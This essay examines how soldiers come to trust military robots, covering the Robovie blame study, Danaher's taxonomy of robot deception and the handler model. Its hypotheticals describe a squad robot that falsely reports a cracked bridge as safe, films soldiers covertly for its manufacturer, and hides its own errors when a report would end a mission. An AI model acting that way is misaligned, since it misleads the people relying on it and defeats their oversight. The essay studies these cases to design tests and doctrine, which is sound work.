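The names did not lead the soldiers to expect human abilities from the robots. They spoke of trust and family when they described their human teammates, but complained that the robots lost radio contact or spun in circles for no apparent reason. Some thought they could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved. That is a reasonable inference when a robot is remotely controlled, because a patient operator drives it patiently. If a robot chooses its own movements, a soldier with the same habit may infer a person's character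 from them even though nobody is driving.

The interviewees also reported that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. One did prefer to keep a familiar robot, because each robot had quirks that took time to learn. But Carpenter told PBS, in *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, that attachment would affect people's decisions. Nathan Gabriel Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) repeats a press report about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A single press report is weak evidence, but so are people's own accounts of what influenced them, especially when they come from a small group of volunteers whom nobody observed at work.

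Later research has not settled the matter. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (King's College London, 2021) called armed forces' trust in such systems "significantly under-researched". *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 papers from 2013 to 2023 and classed only three as surveys, one of them about the American public. The military medics in DARPA's triage research only judged a system's decisions and did not live and work with a machine for months, as bomb-disposal teams do.

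### Accusing a robot of cheating

Naming a robot is very different from blaming it. Psychologists at the University of Washington tested whether people would blame one in the experiment that Zac Cogley cites in defence of punishing robots. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, report the results, and the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes the procedure:

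1. Each of 40 undergraduates chatted with Robovie, a humanlike robot that seemed to act by itself. In fact a researcher in another room controlled it.
2. The student had two minutes to find objects on a list. Finding seven would win $20, and every student found at least seven.
3. Robovie announced that the student had found only five and would not get the prize.
4. After this 15-minute session, a researcher interviewed the student for 50 minutes.

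Most students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In the interviews, 65 percent held it morally accountable to some degree. The team's *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013) shows the interviewers also asked about a vending machine and a human. On average, students held Robovie less accountable than they would a human, but more than a vending machine.

The study had only 40 students, so the margin of error on the 65 percent is about 15 percentage points either way. The students had also just had a friendly conversation with a robot built to look human. Soldiers don't converse with a small attack drone, so the result may be a better guide to how officers will treat a language model that answers their questions all day.

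The students who accused Robovie of lying were partly right, but it was the researchers who had deliberately given them a false count. An army could likewise accuse a robot of lying when it sends false reports because a contractor designed it badly. Time warned in its coverage of the experiment that if robots are to blame, essentially nobody is. The students' answers don't show that people who blame a robot blame its makers any less, but an investigator who stopped at the robot would miss the contractor's responsibility for the design.

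### Three kinds of deception in one squad

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, counts a robot as deceptive if it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals and this serves a further purpose, either the robot's own or that of someone behind it. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about: the world outside the robot, a feeling or ability the robot lacks, or an ability or state it has but hides.

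Dan Maurer's *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?* describes Joe, a fictional robot that serves in an infantry squad. Joe carries ammunition, stands guard, sits with the soldiers while they eat and can tell a dirty joke. It also records and transmits everything it sees and hears. It cannot disobey its programming, desert or suffer.

Suppose a robot named Joe detects a crack in a footbridge but reports that the bridge is safe, because somebody has programmed it to keep patrols on schedule. This is deception about the world. Danaher thinks the rules for a robot in this case should be the same as for a human who told the same lie.

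Suppose Joe tells a soldier who has come back from hospital, "I was worried about you." Critics of social robots would call this a fake feeling, but Danaher argues that it usually isn't deception. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so people judge each other's feelings by behaviour, and Danaher would apply the same standard to robots. If Joe's behaviour is consistent with worry, and rich enough, the soldier is entitled to treat the worry as genuine. This is a claim about evidence and leaves open whether Joe feels anything. If Joe expressed worry but regularly left wounded soldiers behind to rescue crates, the soldier would have good reason to doubt that the worry was genuine.

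This standard is hard to apply in war because the behaviour that matters is rare. A squad may spend two hundred friendly evenings with Joe before its first ambush. An engineer may also look inside Joe and find that it produces the sentence about worry whenever a name returns to the duty list. Danaher would not let such evidence outweigh consistent and complete behaviour. But the squad has seen only part of Joe's behaviour, and the engineer's discovery is a good reason not to expect Joe to protect the soldier.

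The third kind of deception would occur if Joe turned its head away whenever the soldiers wanted privacy while a second camera kept filming them for the manufacturer. Danaher calls this kind betrayal but, following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, holds that betrayal requires a "thick" relation to break, one that people build from shared history, meaning and belonging, as friends and families do. Someone who buys a coffee from a robot has only a thin relation with it. Hiding a capacity is the typical case of betrayal but not the only one, since Danaher allows that a companion robot could also betray its user by constantly giving false information about the world.

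Soldiers probably don't have a thick relation with their robots. Carpenter's interviewees washed and named their robots and remembered what they had been through together, but insisted that the robots were tools. Danaher's alternative, loyalty based on role, suits armies better. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty because of their role, even if neither likes the other, and a robot or the people who control it could have similar duties. The squad would then have grounds to complain about the second camera even if its members cared little for Joe.

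An army would still have to decide whom Joe owes this loyalty to. Danaher says the user, not the manufacturer. But a military robot also serves the chain of command, and a secret recording might prove that the squad had shot a prisoner. Danaher accepts that a greater good can sometimes justify deception, but thinks that loyalty within a thick relation is harder to override. The army can avoid most of this conflict by telling the squad that Joe always records and who receives the recordings. The soldiers may dislike this, but Joe would not be recording them secretly.

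### Knowing what a partner will do and knowing why

Telling soldiers what a robot records gives them one reliable expectation, but they need many others in combat. Heather Roff and David Danks (2018) note in *Trust but Verify* that one type of trust depends only on how predictable or reliable something is, so it applies to all sorts of artefacts. Philosophers often call this reliance. Roff and Danks's slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* call it thin trust and contrast it with thick trust, which requires knowing why a partner acts.

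Thin trust is enough for a rifle, but soldiers need thick trust in one another because battles change quickly and training can't cover every situation. If soldiers know that their machine-gunner values civilians' lives and would not abandon a friend, they can predict a good deal about what the gunner will do in a village unlike any they have trained in.

Roff and Danks argue that an autonomous weapon that makes its own plans fits neither kind of trust. It may do something new even in a familiar place, so soldiers can't easily predict its actions. They are also unlikely to know why it acts as it does, because it does not have human beliefs and desires. So, paradoxically, greater autonomy leads to less trust, at least with the weapons Roff and Danks expected in the near future.

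Soldiers who don't know why a machine did something may supply a reason of their own. Suppose a robot moves between a squad and an enemy machine gun to get better radio reception, and the soldiers conclude that it is protecting them. In the next firefight, reception is better behind a wall, so the robot goes there and leaves the squad exposed. The soldiers observed the robot's first move correctly, but they misjudged the reason for it and so wrongly expected the robot to shield them again.

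A functionalist could object that a machine's reasons need not be human to be useful. If the soldiers knew how the program weighed radio reception against their safety, they could predict the machine's movements in places they had never seen, which would give them much of what thick trust provides. Such predictions would be much harder with a neural network whose priorities nobody can read.

### Soldiers as handlers

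Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, which an army might have to combine. It could assign each machine a specialised handler, as it does with working animals. It could also train the whole unit with the machine, and change how it develops and buys such weapons so that everyone understands them. In July 2026, Wood worked out the first idea in more detail, using combat dogs as the model.

The handler would join the system during its training, learn what data it trains on, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether using the system was lawful and safe, and would be responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining or reprogramming. Wood argues that familiarity with the system matters more than seeing how it works. A dog handler cannot read a dog's brain either, but learns to sense when the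 dog is likely to misbehave.

Wood uses four aspects of trust from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Wood thinks soldiers could come to trust an opaque machine as reliable and capable, and even as ethical if it always held back when civilians were at risk, but doubts that an AI system could be sincere. Sincerity is the aspect closest to honesty, so even Wood, the handler model's main advocate, does not expect the model to show that a machine is honest in the full human sense.

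A handler's impression that a machine is honest might still be evidence that it is honest in the functional sense. To find out, an army could test whether handlers know how the machine would behave in untried conditions or have merely got used to it. Before each exercise, the handler would predict in writing what the machine would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler correctly predicts whether a robot will report its own navigation errors in 19 of 20 familiar situations but in only 11 of 20 unfamiliar ones, about as many as tossing a coin would get right. This handler knows the robot's habits well but has little idea whether it is disposed to admit mistakes.

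A handler who scored 19 in both groups would have shown that they understood the robot, which is more valuable. The robot would not necessarily be honest, because the handler might have correctly predicted that it would hide its errors whenever a report would end the mission. Honesty depends on what the robot does, so the record of its conduct must include occasions when a false report would have been advantageous.

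The most informative part of Wood's proposal is the attempt to break the system. An afternoon of staged temptations may show that the confidence a handler gained over a year of uneventful patrols is misplaced. Wood concedes that pet owners are not always good at predicting what their animals will do, despite knowing them well. The danger is probably greater with machines, because a frightened dog often shows its fear, whereas a neural network that has misclassified an image may give no outward sign. Attachment could also lead handlers to excuse failures that a stranger would report.

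### After a software update

Dogs change too, but their handlers usually see it happen. A software update can change a robot's behaviour overnight while leaving its body, voice and name the same. The handler may then keep trusting the robot based on evidence that no longer applies.

Wood's remedy for excessive attachment makes this problem easier to see. Wood suggests pairing the handler with a program, which the army would install in a robot body shortly before a mission. If a mine destroyed the body, the handler would not lose the partner. By the same logic, an update might replace the partner even if the body were undamaged. Wood doesn't discuss routine updates specifically, but a handler who has a say in reprogramming should at least be told about updates in advance.

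How much of the handler's knowledge of the robot still applies after an update depends on what changed. A new map may not affect the robot's reporting habits, but retraining the network that writes the reports could change all of them. Engineers could run the old and new versions on recordings of the robot's last 1,000 decisions and show the handler every case in which the two differ. The handler could study twelve such cases in an afternoon. But the recordings contain only situations the old version encountered, so the handler would also need to repeat the staged temptations and try new ones.

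Because identical robots share their software, a single update can also make every handler's robot unfamiliar. An army could limit the damage by updating a few robots first and letting their handlers report back. *Principles into Practice*, a British military ethics teaching card, notes that British defence rules require continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lives. Such assessment takes time, and an army that adopts new models as quickly as the Pentagon wants to has little of it.

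### Whether to keep the words

An army could try to prevent false expectations by removing "loyal", "honest" and "fair" from all its writing about machines. Diplomats and lawyers already come close to this. McFarland (2022) observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* that regulatory discussions focus on human control and hardly ever mention relying on trust. The army could write in a manual only that a sentry robot reports each shot within two seconds. An officer who read this would have less reason to believe the robot's casualty reports than one who had read that the robot was honest.

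"Loyal" is even riskier, because it suggests that soldiers owe something in return. Maurer writes that the American soldier's ethos includes never leaving a fallen comrade, and asks whether soldiers would risk their lives for Joe. A manual that called Joe a loyal member of the squad would encourage them to take that risk. Maurer leaves the question open, but the answer has to be no for an army that buys robots to spare soldiers' lives.

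The case for keeping words like "loyal" and "honest" is that soldiers will use them anyway. Carpenter's interviewees named their robots even though they knew the robots were tools. If instructors avoid the words, recruits will learn what they mean from each other or from advertisements. Wood adds that calling an unpredictable system a tool can make people careless with it, whereas thinking of it as something like a dog reminds them that it may act unexpectedly.

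*Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, defines trust in AI more narrowly, as holding certain expectations of its behaviour without reference to intention or morality. But people easily forget such limits. *Principles into Practice* discusses "interpersonal trust" in autonomous weapons, which suggests a relationship between persons. Armed forces also have a motive to prefer this meaning because, as *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) points out, personnel must trust the technology before they will use it.

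The best policy is probably to replace "honest" and "loyal" with precise requirements in specifications and doctrine, and to teach the limits of these words in training. An instructor might tell recruits, "We call this robot honest because it reports its shots accurately. We tested version 4 in clear weather and under jamming. It can't determine what it hit." Recruits would then know when to send someone to check.

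An army could test whether such limits work by giving three groups of soldiers the same robot and the same test record. It would tell one group that the robot is honest, another that it reports its shots accurately, and the third that it is honest only about its shots. In an exercise, the robot would then report a shot and no casualties. If the limits worked, the third group would send medics to check about as often as the second. If the third group behaved like the first, the army should drop the words from training as well.
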